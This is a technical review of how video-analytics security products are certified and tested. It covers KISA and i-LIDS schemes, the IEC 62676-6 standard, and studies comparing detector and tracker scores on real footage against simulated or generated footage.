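KISA tests products on scripted footage. In his slides, Tae-won Lee of KISA divides the making of this footage into analysis, developing "a simulation scenario" and production. According to Ryu and Kim, each event is usually staged for three cameras, at short, medium and long range. The footage includes rain, snow and fog, at times of day ranging from sunrise to night. Each clip lasts no more than ten minutes.

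Kim's *U+ Intelligent CCTV Receives KISA Certification in Intrusion, Loitering, and Arson Detection* reports that an alert counts as correct if it comes from two seconds before the event to ten seconds after it. To pass, a system must be at least 90 per cent accurate. That was still the rule in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*, but the article does not explain how false alerts affect the percentage. If false alerts barely lower it, a maker could pass by setting the alert threshold very low, and a site that copied the setting would get many false alarms. Short clips built around an event would also contain little uneventful footage in which false alerts could occur.

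Publishing the pass mark makes the Korean certificate easier to interpret than the British one, but chance can decide the result for a system close to the mark. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 30 test clips with one event each. A system with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would get 27 or more right, and so pass, about one time in three, and a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would also fail about one time in three. The certificate supports at most the pass-mark claim, not the ranking claim, because a buyer can't use it to work out which of the many companies that passed has the best product.

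Companies sometimes treat the certificate as proof of more than the test measures. ADT Caps, the company in the Asia Economy article, passed in the "marketing" field, which tests whether a system can follow one person's entry and exit in a crowded place. The article presents this as official recognition that the cameras are suitable for preventing theft in busy or unstaffed shops. But a system can follow a customer from the door to the till and back without detecting that the customer has pocketed something.

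Ryu and Kim, writing about training footage, question the use of simple scenarios. They point out that someone who walks around, or who often turns up in one place, is not necessarily loitering. They also want footage of fires to show how real fires start and how smoke develops. The same concerns apply to test footage, because if every loiterer in the library walks in circles, a system can pass by detecting that movement.

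### The international standard

IEC 62676-6, a standard for video analytics, sets out methods for testing products and rules for grading them. It separates core capability, such as detecting that something has stopped, from complex capability, which involves scenarios that combine these simple activities. The complex scenarios include loitering, tailgating, a person on the ground, an abandoned object and a possible vehicle attack.

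The separation is useful because a failure at the simple level can explain a failure at the complex one. A system that loses track of a bag when someone walks in front of it can't time how long the bag has been alone. If a laboratory reports both results, the buyer can see whether the tracking or the rule failed.

The standard also grades the "degree of difficulty" of a test, using criteria that cover indoor and outdoor scenes, night, cloudy conditions with poor light or heavy shadows, camera shake from wind or vibration, and obscuration of the target. The stated aim is to test performance under known levels of operating stress. This could help with the condition claim, because someone mounting cameras on tall poles at a windy port would learn more from a result for camera shake than from an overall pass. But the result would help only if shake in the test footage affects the software in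 the same way as shake at the port, which a grade alone does not establish.

Some test configurations include ground truth labels and others do not. Without labels, a person can still check whether each alert was right. Finding missed events takes much longer, because someone has to watch all the footage, including the hours without alerts. A test without labels can therefore give a fair estimate of precision but easily overstates recall.

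The IEC standard draws on several national schemes, and its annexes include i-LIDS scenario definitions, a Korean evaluation method and a long list of test sequences from a Chinese industry library. These annexes are informative (guidance), whereas those on capabilities and degrees of difficulty are normative (requirements). If two laboratories can follow the standard with different footage, the same grade may be easier to earn at one than at the other. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

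One annex covers using an LED monitor as a test target, and another covers creating footage for cameras with built-in analytics. Both are relevant to an old complaint about i-LIDS, the British tests. Crouwell, who ran a surveillance company, objected in *How useful is the Home Office's i-LIDS video analytics tests* that they suited software on a PC and neglected network cameras with built-in analytics, which were becoming common at the time. Pointing a camera at a screen tests its lens and sensor too, but a screen can't reproduce the full range of brightness at a real site, such as headlights in a dark yard.

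### What a buyer can conclude from a certificate

No published audit or study appears to compare certified products' test results with their performance at working sites, for either i-LIDS or the KISA certificate, so the pass marks have no known connection to field performance. KISA's 90 per cent is a round number, and a shop and a power station are unlikely to need the same one. Checking a pass mark properly would be difficult because it would require field results from products that failed as well as from products that passed, and buyers who rely on certificates don't install products that failed.

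There is still a good case for certificates. The obvious alternative is vendors' own figures, for which each vendor can choose its own footage, event definitions and time limits. i-LIDS tested every product in a scenario on the same private evaluation video, under the same rules. Crouwell says the i-LIDS badge helped companies win contracts in Britain, the Middle East and the Far East, so they had a reason to improve their products enough to earn it.

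A certificate scheme is probably better at identifying bad products than at confirming good ones. A product that can't detect actors between two fences, in camera views its own maker has tuned it for, is unlikely to do better at a muddy building site. But a pass shows only that the product can work when experts set it up for a familiar scene, so it may still fail when an installer sets it up somewhere else.

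The small number of camera views is a serious weakness because makers could tune their systems to the scenes in the i-LIDS evaluation set, even though keeping the set private prevented them from tuning to its particular events. The Home Office states that the private footage for the airport tracking scenario has exactly the same fields of view as the public sets. For the other scenarios, makers optimised a channel for each view. The evaluation therefore included no held-out site, meaning a site whose footage the maker has used neither to train nor to tune the system. In wildlife research by Miller and colleagues, accuracy at familiar cameras was an imperfect guide to accuracy at new ones, even across a large number of models.

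Real sites also vary in ways that two or three views can't cover. According to CPNI's guidance, each site has its own characteristics and problems, such as dense vegetation along a fence, which affects video analytics. Marcenaro (2016), in a review of test datasets for the European Union, concluded that not all of them can be used in all real environments. The size of the intruder in the picture also matters. In the i-LIDS sterile zone footage, a standard test target placed where the intruder leaves the zone takes up between 10 and 30 per cent of the screen height. Intruders will look smaller than that at a site that uses one camera to watch a very long fence, and the certificate doesn't cover them.

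Tuning a system for each camera view is legitimate, since installers do the same at real sites, but they have far less footage to work with. A manufacturer tuning a system for i-LIDS could use about 48 hours of labelled footage from the scenario, including acted intrusions in various kinds of weather. An installer is unlikely to have even an hour. The laboratory certified the software together with an expert set-up, but the customer receives only the software.

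Test footage also goes out of date. i-LIDS frames measure 704 by 576 pixels, about a twelfth of the pixel count of ADT Caps's five-megapixel camera. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. The low resolution may make the test harder than a modern site, but it may also cause errors in a detector that was trained on sharp images and would do well at such a site. The scripted behaviour also becomes outdated if intruders learn new methods. A certificate can stop applying to a product if a software update replaces the detector that the laboratory tested.

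Keeping a library current costs money, and Britain eventually stopped updating its own. *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a withdrawn government web page, records that distribution of the footage ended in November 2014. The government had already stopped offering evaluations for the airport tracking scenario because too few companies submitted systems. According to BRE's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, a notice from a company that carried out i-LIDS tests, the whole programme has shut down. CPNI's successor planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025.

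British installers have to test a system again after they put it in. NSI's *Marking table for BS 8418 2021 CCTV systems* (2021), a checklist for inspecting security installations, treats it as a fault if the installer has no agreed test plan for the finished system, or if the installer's tests did not verify that the system meets the site's operational requirements. These tests use the site's own cameras, lighting and settings, which no test library can supply. But if the system raises an alert when the installer walks along the fence at noon, that is evidence that it detects people walking there at noon, not that it would detect someone crawling there in the rain at night.

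## The same detector on real footage and on its simulated copy

Running one detector on real footage and on its simulated copy tests the level, ranking and condition claims directly, because any difference between the two scores must come from the pictures, the labels or chance. Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO did this with a large and a small version of YOLOv8, a popular object detector. Both versions had been trained on a public collection of photographs, not on the simulation. The researchers tested how well each version detected vehicles in five driving scenes and at one road junction, where the camera was fixed, as in most security installations.

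### A junction by day and by night

The team took four 15-minute recordings of a junction in Eindhoven, one for each combination of day or night and dry or rainy weather, and labelled the vehicles in 60 frames from each. They then rebuilt the junction in a game engine from aerial photographs and public 3D models of the buildings. Street lamps and headlights lit the night scenes, and a more reflective road surface represented rain. A program placed cars and trucks at random along the lanes, about eight cars to every truck, instead of reproducing the recorded traffic, so the simulated frames do not correspond to individual real ones. The engine rendered 1,000 frames for each condition.

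The table gives each model's average precision (AP). The required overlap between box and label was only a quarter, which is lenient.

| Condition | Larger model, real | Larger model, simulated | Smaller model, real | Smaller model, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

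The larger model scores higher in every condition on both kinds of footage, so the simulated test ranks the two models correctly. Most buyers would have guessed that ranking from the models' sizes. But the simulated scores exaggerate the larger model's lead. In night rain it is ahead by 0.08 on real footage and by 0.21 on simulated footage. A buyer relying on the simulated scores to decide whether the larger model justifies more expensive hardware would overestimate the benefit.

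The simulated scores predict the level of the real scores less well. All eight are lower than the corresponding real scores, by 0.02 to 0.28 and by 0.13 on average. A tester can't correct them by adding 0.13 to each, because the gap depends on both the model and the condition.

For the condition claim, what matters is how much each change of light or weather alters the score:

| Change | Larger model, real | Larger model, simulated | Smaller model, real | Smaller model, simulated |
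|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night, dry | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Dry to rain, by day | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Dry to rain, at night | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.11 | +0.02 |

In the real recordings, darkness alone did little harm, and the large drop in score came with rain at night. The simulation greatly overstates the effect of darkness and misses the effect of rain in the dark, so an installer who relied on it would pay for floodlights and ignore the rain. The larger model's simulated score for night rain (0.59) is close to its real score (0.61) only because these two errors cancel out.

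The larger model's misses show the same problem. On the dry night, it missed 22 per cent of the labelled vehicles in the real frames and 37 per cent in the simulated ones, where it often overlooked distant cars. The share of false detections also differed between real and simulated footage, but not always in the same direction. In daytime rain, 23 per cent of the model's boxes were false on real footage and 11 per cent on simulated footage. On the dry night, the figures were 10 and 18 per cent.

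The simulation could still have shown a developer some of the kinds of error to expect. For example, the detectors regularly classified vehicles in the top corners of the frame as aeroplanes on both real and simulated footage. The simulation was less informative about trucks, which the detectors very often missed or classified as cars. AP averages over classes, so trucks account for half the score even though only about one in nine rendered vehicles is a truck. Scoring cars alone brought the real and simulated results closer, but most of the differences remained statistically significant.

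Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues write that simulated environments can reproduce many of the performance trends seen in real tests. At the junction, simulation reproduced the ranking of the models and the effect of daytime rain, but not the effect of darkness or of rain at night.

The comparison uses little real footage. Each condition has only one real recording, so something else about the rainy night, such as its traffic, may have caused part of the drop. The 60 frames per condition contain between 201 and 461 labelled vehicles. Differences of a few points could be chance, though a 15-point difference in misses on the dry night probably isn't. Comparing two real recordings made in the same conditions would show how much scores vary without a simulator. Elmquist and colleagues recommend this as a baseline for judging a simulator.

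The biggest limitation for security is that the detectors were tested on vehicles. Cars are large and rigid, and their lights are on at night, which may be why real darkness lowered the detectors' scores by only 3 points. An intruder in dark clothes carries no lights, so darkness could lower scores for detecting people much more.

### Why the scores differ

For the driving scenes, Fokkinga and colleagues used the five KITTI recordings that Virtual KITTI 2 copies frame by frame. The table shows the larger model's results, with precision and recall calculated from the published counts of false detections and missed vehicles.

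| Scene | AP, real / copy | Recall, real / copy | Precision, real / copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.80 |
| Urban road and busy junction | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.74 |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.83 |
| Highway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.75 |

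In three of the scenes, AP on the copy is within 0.03 of AP on the real footage. But precision is 20 to 34 points higher on the copy in every scene. This difference barely affects AP, probably because most of the false boxes have low confidence and so rank last when AP is calculated. A guard would still notice those boxes at a site with a low alert threshold.

The easiest scene (the forest road) and the hardest (the urban road) are also the same on the copies as on real footage. The other three rank in a different order, and the scene with the mostly still camera moves from fourth on real footage to second on the copies. The smaller model shows the same pattern.

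Much of the difference comes from the labels. In the crowded urban scene, the copy has 5,327 labelled vehicles and the real footage only 2,898. People labelled the real footage and left out many cars that were largely hidden behind others, so some correct detections counted as false. Software labelled the copy and included cars that a person can hardly see, so the detector was marked down for missing them. Fokkinga and colleagues had tried to prevent this by deleting every label less than 15 pixels wide or high, but a size limit doesn't remove the label of a large car that is almost completely hidden.

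*Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the first Virtual KITTI, describes how subjective the human labels are. Annotators usually drew boxes slightly larger than the cars, and the margins varied from person to person. They also disagreed about whether a car was "partly" or "largely" hidden, which matters because heavily hidden cars are left out of the scoring. Software labels the copies consistently, but someone still has to choose the rule it applies. The team set limits for each scene on how much of a car could be hidden or cut off, to match the human labels as closely as possible.

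Automatic and human labels can both be unsuitable for a security test. If only a person's sleeve shows from behind a van, the system may be penalized under automatic labeling for not raising an alert that no guard would expect. If a human annotator overlooks the sleeve, a correct alert would be counted as false.

Labels don't explain all of the difference between the real footage and the copy. The forest road has 1,413 labelled vehicles in both versions, yet the larger model output 2,503 boxes on the real footage and 1,591 on the copy. Fokkinga and colleagues examined the images and found that many objects in the real scene were missing from the copy. One real frame shows at least five cars where the copy has three. The researchers also suspect that the real backgrounds contain more visual noise, which would produce more false detections. The simulated junction was also much less cluttered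 than the real one, with fewer bicycles and people.

Missing clutter matters even more for people than for vehicles. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes roadside laser-scanner detectors trained on a digital twin, or simulated copy. On real scans, two thirds of their high-confidence pedestrian detections were street clutter that the twin did not contain. A test on the twin could not have revealed these errors. For the same reason, a test on a simulated copy of a yard is likely to understate false alarms if the copy includes the fence and buildings but leaves out the bins, tarpaulins and stacked pallets.

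Most testers who use simulation have no labelled real footage to compare it with, so Fokkinga and colleagues tried to check a simulated copy without labels. They plotted the confidence of each detection against its height in the picture, which indicates distance from the camera, and tested whether the curves for real and simulated footage differed. The check was unreliable. For the smaller model, the curves for the crowded urban scene did not differ significantly, although AP was 0.70 on the real footage and 0.55 on the copy. The curves for the urban road did differ, although AP was almost equal (0.36 and 0.35).

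### When equal scores hide different behaviour

Gaidon and colleagues made the best-known claim that results on real footage and on a simulated copy agree. They ran two car trackers on the five KITTI scenes and on the original Virtual KITTI copies, and scored them by multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / labelled objects.

One car tracker averaged 81.7 per cent on the real videos and 82.2 per cent on their simulated copies, and the other averaged 85.9 and 86.0 per cent. The team concluded that the gap between real and virtual worlds is small.

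However, they had tuned the trackers to make the gap between the real and simulated scores small. For each real video and its copy, an automatic search for tracker settings favoured those that gave high and similar scores on both. Cabon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer detector and the improved rendering of Virtual KITTI 2. They claim only that, for every pair, some settings give high and similar scores. Someone who has only the simulated footage can't find those settings, because the search also needs the score on the real footage.

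The two trackers also ranked in the same order on the real videos and their simulated copies in all five scenes, including the forest road, where the tracker that lost the other four scenes won. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because tuning had made each tracker's scores on the real and simulated videos almost equal, so the order could hardly change.

Even after tuning, the trackers made different errors on the real videos and the copies. Both had higher precision and lower recall on the copies, differences that largely cancel out in MOTA. The weaker tracker followed 73.9 per cent of the cars for at least four fifths of their time in view on the real videos, but only 63.9 per cent on the copies. A loitering alarm depends on unbroken tracks, so the matching MOTA scores would be misleading for that purpose.

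In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) removed the labelling problem by using a generative model to make a synthetic image from the label map of each real one. Both images in a pair therefore had exactly the same ground truth. They studied a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or person, and scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the network's output and the label agree divided by the total area they cover.

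Images that were difficult in synthetic form tended to be difficult in real form too. Averaged over all classes, the correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.40 across 500 image pairs and 0.46 across a larger set of 15,000, for which other networks had produced the label maps. Synthetic scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in real scores. For cars and for people, the correlation was about 0.7, which accounts for about half. A tester could reasonably use the synthetic images to choose which street scenes with people to examine more closely, but many of those choices would be wrong.

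Rosenzweig and colleagues also tested the error claim. For large areas such as roads and buildings, the network confused classes in similar ways on real and synthetic images in the larger set. For other classes, the errors did not always transfer. They then trained a simple program to tell from the network's output alone whether the input was real or synthetic. It was highly accurate for most classes, and more so when given only the network's errors. Classes with nearly equal IoU on real and synthetic images were no harder for the program than classes with a large gap in IoU.

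This was a favourable case for simulation, because the generative model and the network were both trained on the dataset that supplied the test images. A security product's detector and the simulator used to test it would rarely both be trained on footage from the site where the product is deployed.

### Rendered weather and light

When Gaidon and colleagues added fog to their simulated copies and changed nothing else, the two trackers' MOTA fell by 45 and 57 points. Fokkinga and colleagues left the weather versions out of their comparison because no matching real recordings exist.

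One useful check is to render the same change in two ways. Cabon and colleagues did this with a single tracker on the old and new versions of Virtual KITTI, which have identical roads, cars and camera paths:

| Change | Loss of MOTA, old rendering | Loss of MOTA, new rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 72.8 points | 79.6 points |
| Rain | 29.8 points | 16.5 points |
| Sunset | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
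| Morning | 6.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Overcast | 4.5 points | 0.3 points |

The conditions rank in the same order in both versions, so a tester could fairly conclude that fog is the most harmful and rain the next. But the size of the effect depends on how the programmers drew the weather and lighting. Rain looks almost twice as harmful in the old version as in the new one, and morning light seven times as harmful. Without real recordings, nobody can tell which version's figures are closer to the truth.

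A more photorealistic simulation can produce results further from those on real footage. Cabon and colleagues tested a network that estimates distances from a single camera. On an urban road, its average relative error was 0.11 on the real video, 0.16 on the older simulated copy and 0.23 on the newer, more photorealistic copy.

In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained models on clear-weather footage and tested them in other conditions. On the rendered footage, a standard detector's AP fell from 0.47 on a clear day to 0.41 in rain and 0.15 at night. Darkness also appeared much more harmful than rain in the rendered footage of the Eindhoven junction, but the real recordings from that junction did not show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues found that weather had broadly similar effects in rendered and real footage, but this is weaker evidence than a paired test because their two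 datasets also differ in streets, traffic and cameras.

### People under fixed cameras

The experiment closest to ordinary security video comes from a TU Wien bachelor's thesis, *Generating Synthetic Training Data for Video Surveillance Applications* (Eschner, 2019). Eschner took four clips from a surveillance camera at the side entrance of an office building, each showing one or two people walking or running, and rebuilt the scene in a game engine. Eschner matched the virtual camera to the real one by laying a real frame over the rendered view and adjusting the virtual camera until the two lined up. Eschner then ran two trackers on both versions, a commercial one from the company that supplied the clips and an open-source one that needs a person to mark the starting position.

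Both trackers did worse on the copies. In the first three clips, the commercial tracker's boxes overlapped the ground truth by an average of 0.70 on the real video and 0.59 on the copies. In one copy, it began to follow a walking person about 60 frames late, or 2.4 seconds at the copy's frame rate. In the last clip, both trackers followed two running people to the end of the real video but lost them partway through the copy. The commercial tracker had the higher overlap for every person in the first three clips, in both versions, so the copies gave the same ranking as the real video.

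Eschner traces many of the errors to shadows. The real clips had diffuse light, while the game engine drew stronger shadows that the trackers mistook for part of the person. A slightly wrong light setting therefore made a commercial product look worse than it was. The clips total only 1,085 frames, and Eschner describes the test as more a proof of concept than a conclusive evaluation of simulated footage.

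In Eschner's clips, as at the junction, the simulated footage was harder than the real footage. The makers of a crowd simulator for surveillance research got the opposite result. Bisagno, Garau and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Simulation Framework for Visual and Behavioral Fidelity in Crowd Analysis*, ran an existing network that outlines objects on simulated and real footage. The overall scores were almost identical, but the scores by size were not:

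| Objects | AP, simulated | AP, real |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Small | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Medium | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The network did better on the simulated footage at every figure size. The overall scores can still match if the simulated footage has a larger share of small figures, which are the hardest to outline. That overall agreement would mislead a buyer whose cameras watch a distant fence, because the simulated score for small figures is 15 points too high. The simulated and real scenes differed in content, which may explain part of this gap.

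Companies that sell simulation also publish comparisons, and they have an interest in finding a small gap. Parallel Domain's *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) tests three pedestrian detectors on 245 real frames from car cameras and on frames from the company's own simulator. The scenes were similar but not matched, which the company acknowledges as a limitation. The company concludes that its simulator is a "reliable proxy" because the gap, averaged over three measures, was at most 10 per cent. The paper's summary gives the difference in AP as 1 to 3 per cent, but the detailed results show a difference of 9.8 points for one of the detectors.

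The direction of the gap matters more to a buyer than its average size. Parallel Domain lists an AP difference of −0.098 for one detector and +0.029 for another, so switching from real to simulated footage shifts one detector's AP relative to the other's by almost 13 points, which could reverse their ranking.

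## Models trained and tested inside the same simulation

The detectors in most of the paired tests were trained on images from outside the simulation, but many models in published research are trained on simulated footage. Their developers usually hold back part of that footage for testing. The resulting scores are likely to be inflated, because the models can rely on features of the simulation that real video doesn't have.

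### Renderer shortcuts

Simulated footage contains many misleading cues that a model can learn during training. A game engine reuses a limited stock of textures, characters and recorded movements, and scene builders tend to place cameras similarly. A renderer shortcut is a cue of this kind that works on simulated footage but fails on real footage.

Suppose a developer renders 1,000 clips of people climbing a fence and 1,000 of people walking past it. When a character starts to climb, the engine switches from a walking animation to a climbing one, and the feet jump by a few pixels between two frames, which nobody notices. The developer trains a model on 800 clips of each kind and tests it on the rest, which show different yards, weather and clothes. The model detects 190 of the 200 climbs, a recall of 0.95, mostly by detecting the jump. Real people's feet don't jump this way when they start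 to climb, so at a real site the model detects only the 40 per cent of climbs it can recognise from the climbing itself. It may also raise false alarms when a congested network drops frames, because the feet of people walking past then seem to jump.

Suppose a second model never learned to rely on the jump and detects 80 per cent of climbs on both kinds of footage. It scores 15 points lower than the first model in the simulated test but 40 points higher at the site. Because of the shortcut, the test puts the two models in the wrong order and also overstates the first model's accuracy at the site.

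Testing on held-out clips can't reveal the problem because they contain the same jump. Dividing the footage more strictly helps only partly. Acsintoae and colleagues put different abnormal events in UBnormal's training set (falling, crawling, dancing) and test set (running, seizures, car crashes). They also included every category of object in both normal and abnormal videos, so a skateboard alone doesn't mark a video as abnormal. But all the videos were animated with the same software and the same few characters, so any quirk of the animation could appear in both sets.

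Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a finding that synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine detail, probably because their textures are more limited. Staged footage can also contain shortcuts, since the same few people often perform the events. In the Avenue dataset, for example, a detector could get credit for reacting to one performer's blue trousers.

### How scores change outside the simulation

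Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this problem on driving images. In *How much real data do we actually need*, they trained a small detector separately on three real and three rendered datasets, using about 13,000 images from each, and tested every version on all six. The versions trained on rendered images did very well on held-out images from their own dataset but worse on every other dataset, including the other rendered ones. They must therefore have learned things specific to one simulation, not just to rendered images in general.

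In *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, Tan, Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025) studied road junctions seen from a fixed position, which is closer to security video. They used event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. The driving simulator CARLA imitates such a camera by comparing successive rendered frames, so its output is unnaturally regular and lacks realistic noise. The team trained seven copies of one detector, each on the same amount of footage but with a different share of real recordings. They scored each copy on a validation set that was just under half simulated, and then on a separate test set.

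| Real share of training footage | AP, half-simulated validation set | AP, test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 29% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 43% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 57% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 71% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 86% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The copy trained on the largest amount of real footage came last on the half-simulated set and first on the test set, so a developer who chose by the half-simulated set would have rejected the best detector. The Spearman correlation between scores on the two sets is 0.21, but it would be 0.94 without that copy.

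The paper describes the test set as just under half simulated in one passage and as fully real in others. The scores fit the second description better. If the validation and test sets were both half simulated, the model trained only on simulated footage should have scored about the same on each, but its AP was more than four times as high on the validation set.

Pistachio provides the most detailed evidence on generated footage. Li and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors on its videos and tested them on held-out Pistachio videos and on three collections filmed with cameras. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the measure also used in the UBnormal results. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

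| Test footage | Fed-WSVAD | CLIP-TSA |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 83.2% | 80.9% |
| MSAD | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| XD-Violence | 70.1% | 86.2% |
| UCF-Crime | 55.7% | 61.6% |

On MSAD, both detectors scored within 4 points of their Pistachio results, and CLIP-TSA did better on XD-Violence than on Pistachio. On UCF-Crime, neither did much better than guessing, although CLIP-TSA reached 82.6 per cent when the team trained it on UCF-Crime videos. The weak UCF-Crime scores are a poor sign for security use, because that dataset consists largely of low-resolution video from fixed surveillance cameras. Li and colleagues warn that Pistachio can't replace real data for tasks restricted to such cameras.

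The ranking also changed between datasets. Fed-WSVAD was ahead on Pistachio and MSAD, and CLIP-TSA was ahead on the other two. Even Fed-WSVAD's good result on MSAD depends on the measure, since its average precision fell from 0.72 on Pistachio to 0.24 on MSAD. Average precision depends on how common abnormal frames are, so the detector may not be the only cause of that drop.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their models had merely learned the quirks of Wan, the video generator that produced Pistachio. They built two more test sets with other generators, Cosmos and Hailuo. The models trained on Pistachio reached an AUC of 85.2 per cent on the Cosmos set and 82.3 per cent on the Hailuo set. This is good evidence that the models don't rely on quirks found only in Wan's videos, but they could still rely on quirks common to all three generators.

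The stories in Pistachio's videos progress from normal activity to an incident, so a model could also do better by simply giving higher scores to later frames. People removed videos with obvious signs of AI generation, but a neural network may be able to use signs that people can't see.

Shortcuts can also make a comparison between products unfair. VADTree, a detector that Li and colleagues ran without training it on Pistachio, had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.72 for the best detector trained on it. They attribute the low score to Pistachio's varied normal activity, which a detector without such training handles badly. VADTree may be a worse detector, or it may have scored lower because the others were trained on the same kind of video. A buyer comparing two vendors' products on generated footage would face the same uncertainty if only one product had been trained on similar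 footage.

Adding real clips to a simulated test set is one way to expose shortcuts. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) does this in a benchmark of incidents seen from a vehicle, such as a child running away from a parent. Most of the footage comes from the CARLA driving simulator. The benchmark also includes matching rendered clips in which the incident does not happen, so a model can't succeed by recognising the scene.

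Only six of the 60 test clips are real, and the benchmark gives no separate score for them, so a detector could fail on all six and still rank first. Of the 43 normal clips, 28 come from an outside CARLA dataset of ordinary driving, so a model could also learn to treat the look of that dataset as a sign that nothing is wrong. This shortcut mattered little in practice, because even the best of the 11 detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an AUC of only 57.2 per cent.

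### When training on simulated footage works

Simulated footage can still be useful for training despite shortcuts. For example, training with UBnormal improved a detector's results on Avenue and ShanghaiTech. Acsintoae and colleagues used a neural network to make the animated figures look more like the people in those datasets, but the detector could also improve without this step.

A stronger result comes from *MOTSynth* (2021), which introduced a dataset of street scenes recorded in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The researchers turned 579 game characters into more than 9,500 different-looking people, used nine kinds of weather, and recorded every scene by day and by night. They trained four detectors on these scenes and tested them on MOT17 and MOT20, two sets of real crowd video. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on COCO, a large general collection of real photographs.

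All four detectors scored higher on MOT17 when trained only on footage from the game than when trained on a large set of real photographs, by about 2 to 4 points of average precision (AP). The advantage was larger on the more crowded MOT20, where the AP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

The comparison favours the game footage in one respect, because its makers filled the scenes with crowds like those in the two benchmarks, while COCO shows everyday objects of all kinds. Real street video would have been a stronger baseline. All the detectors also started from weights trained on ImageNet, another collection of real photographs, so none of them learned from the game footage alone.

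Models with the same AP can also differ in how many false boxes they output, which matters for security. Faster R-CNN trained on 72 of the 576 game clips matched the COCO version's AP on MOT17 (0.77) but output 50 per cent more false boxes. When trained on all 576 clips, it output almost the same number of false boxes as the COCO version.

*Diffusion Dataset Generation* (Farley, Zand and Greenspan, 2023) trained Faster R-CNN on even fewer of the game's clips. The detector's AP on MOT17 was 0.50 with one clip, 0.64 with four and 0.71 with 61, compared with 0.79 for the full set in the original experiment. *MOTSynth* concludes that variety matters far more than the amount of footage. These figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because adding clips increases both variety and the amount of footage.

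Farley and colleagues then added generated images to the game footage and reported gains in AP of up to 27.3 per cent. One of their image generators was trained on MOT17, the dataset they used for testing. Generated footage can therefore carry information from a real dataset into training, so a good result on that dataset may not extend to other places.

Results improve further when developers add a few real images. In *Synthetic data for deep learning in object detection tasks*, Dergachov and Aizatskyi trained models to detect cars in drone images. They rendered three versions of a training set, studying the errors from each to improve the next. They then continued training on small random samples of real images. The table gives average precision on real test images.

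| Rendered training set | No real images | 50 real | 100 real | 200 real | 400 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Second version | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Third version | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

With the third version, 50 real images gave almost the same result as 400 with the first. A model trained on all 5,244 real training images still did better than any of these, at 0.67. The study has no model trained on 50 or 400 real images alone, so the table can't show how much the rendered images contributed overall.

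Nowruzi and colleagues trained a detector on a tenth of one real dataset, and its precision for people was 0.33. Adding images from a video game raised precision to 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the full real dataset, with about the same recall as the full dataset. For cars, the full real dataset gave better precision and recall than the mix.

A similar approach largely solved Pistachio's problem with UCF-Crime. CLIP-TSA reached an AUC of 84.0 per cent when trained on Pistachio and a tenth of UCF-Crime's training videos, slightly higher than when trained on all of UCF-Crime's training videos without Pistachio.

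Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a little real data may help by correcting shortcuts. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images might be enough to change those combinations, while relearning the simple features would take far more. But they treat the question as open, and the real images could also help by showing the model what the real camera's images look like. If the shortcut explanation is right, these gains are a sign that models trained only on simulated footage often rely on shortcuts.

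### Why good training footage can make a poor test

The successes above are all scores on real images. They show that a model can learn something useful from simulated footage, but not that its score on simulated footage would have predicted its score on real images. MOTSynth, for example, reserves 192 game clips for validation, and nobody in them also appears in the training clips. But the streets, movements and 579 basic characters in both sets come from the same game.

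The fence example shows how little a test can register even when training is going well. Let k be the share of climbs that a model recognises from the climbing itself, and c the share of the remaining climbs that it catches through the jump. Then its simulated score T and field figure F are

T = k + (1 − k)c and F = k.

The first model had k = 0.40 and T = 0.95, which makes c about 0.92. Suppose the developer adds more varied climbs to the training set and k rises to 0.70. Recall at the site rises by 30 points, but the simulated score rises only from 0.95 to about 0.98. A developer looking only at the simulated score might decide that the new footage wasn't worth the cost.

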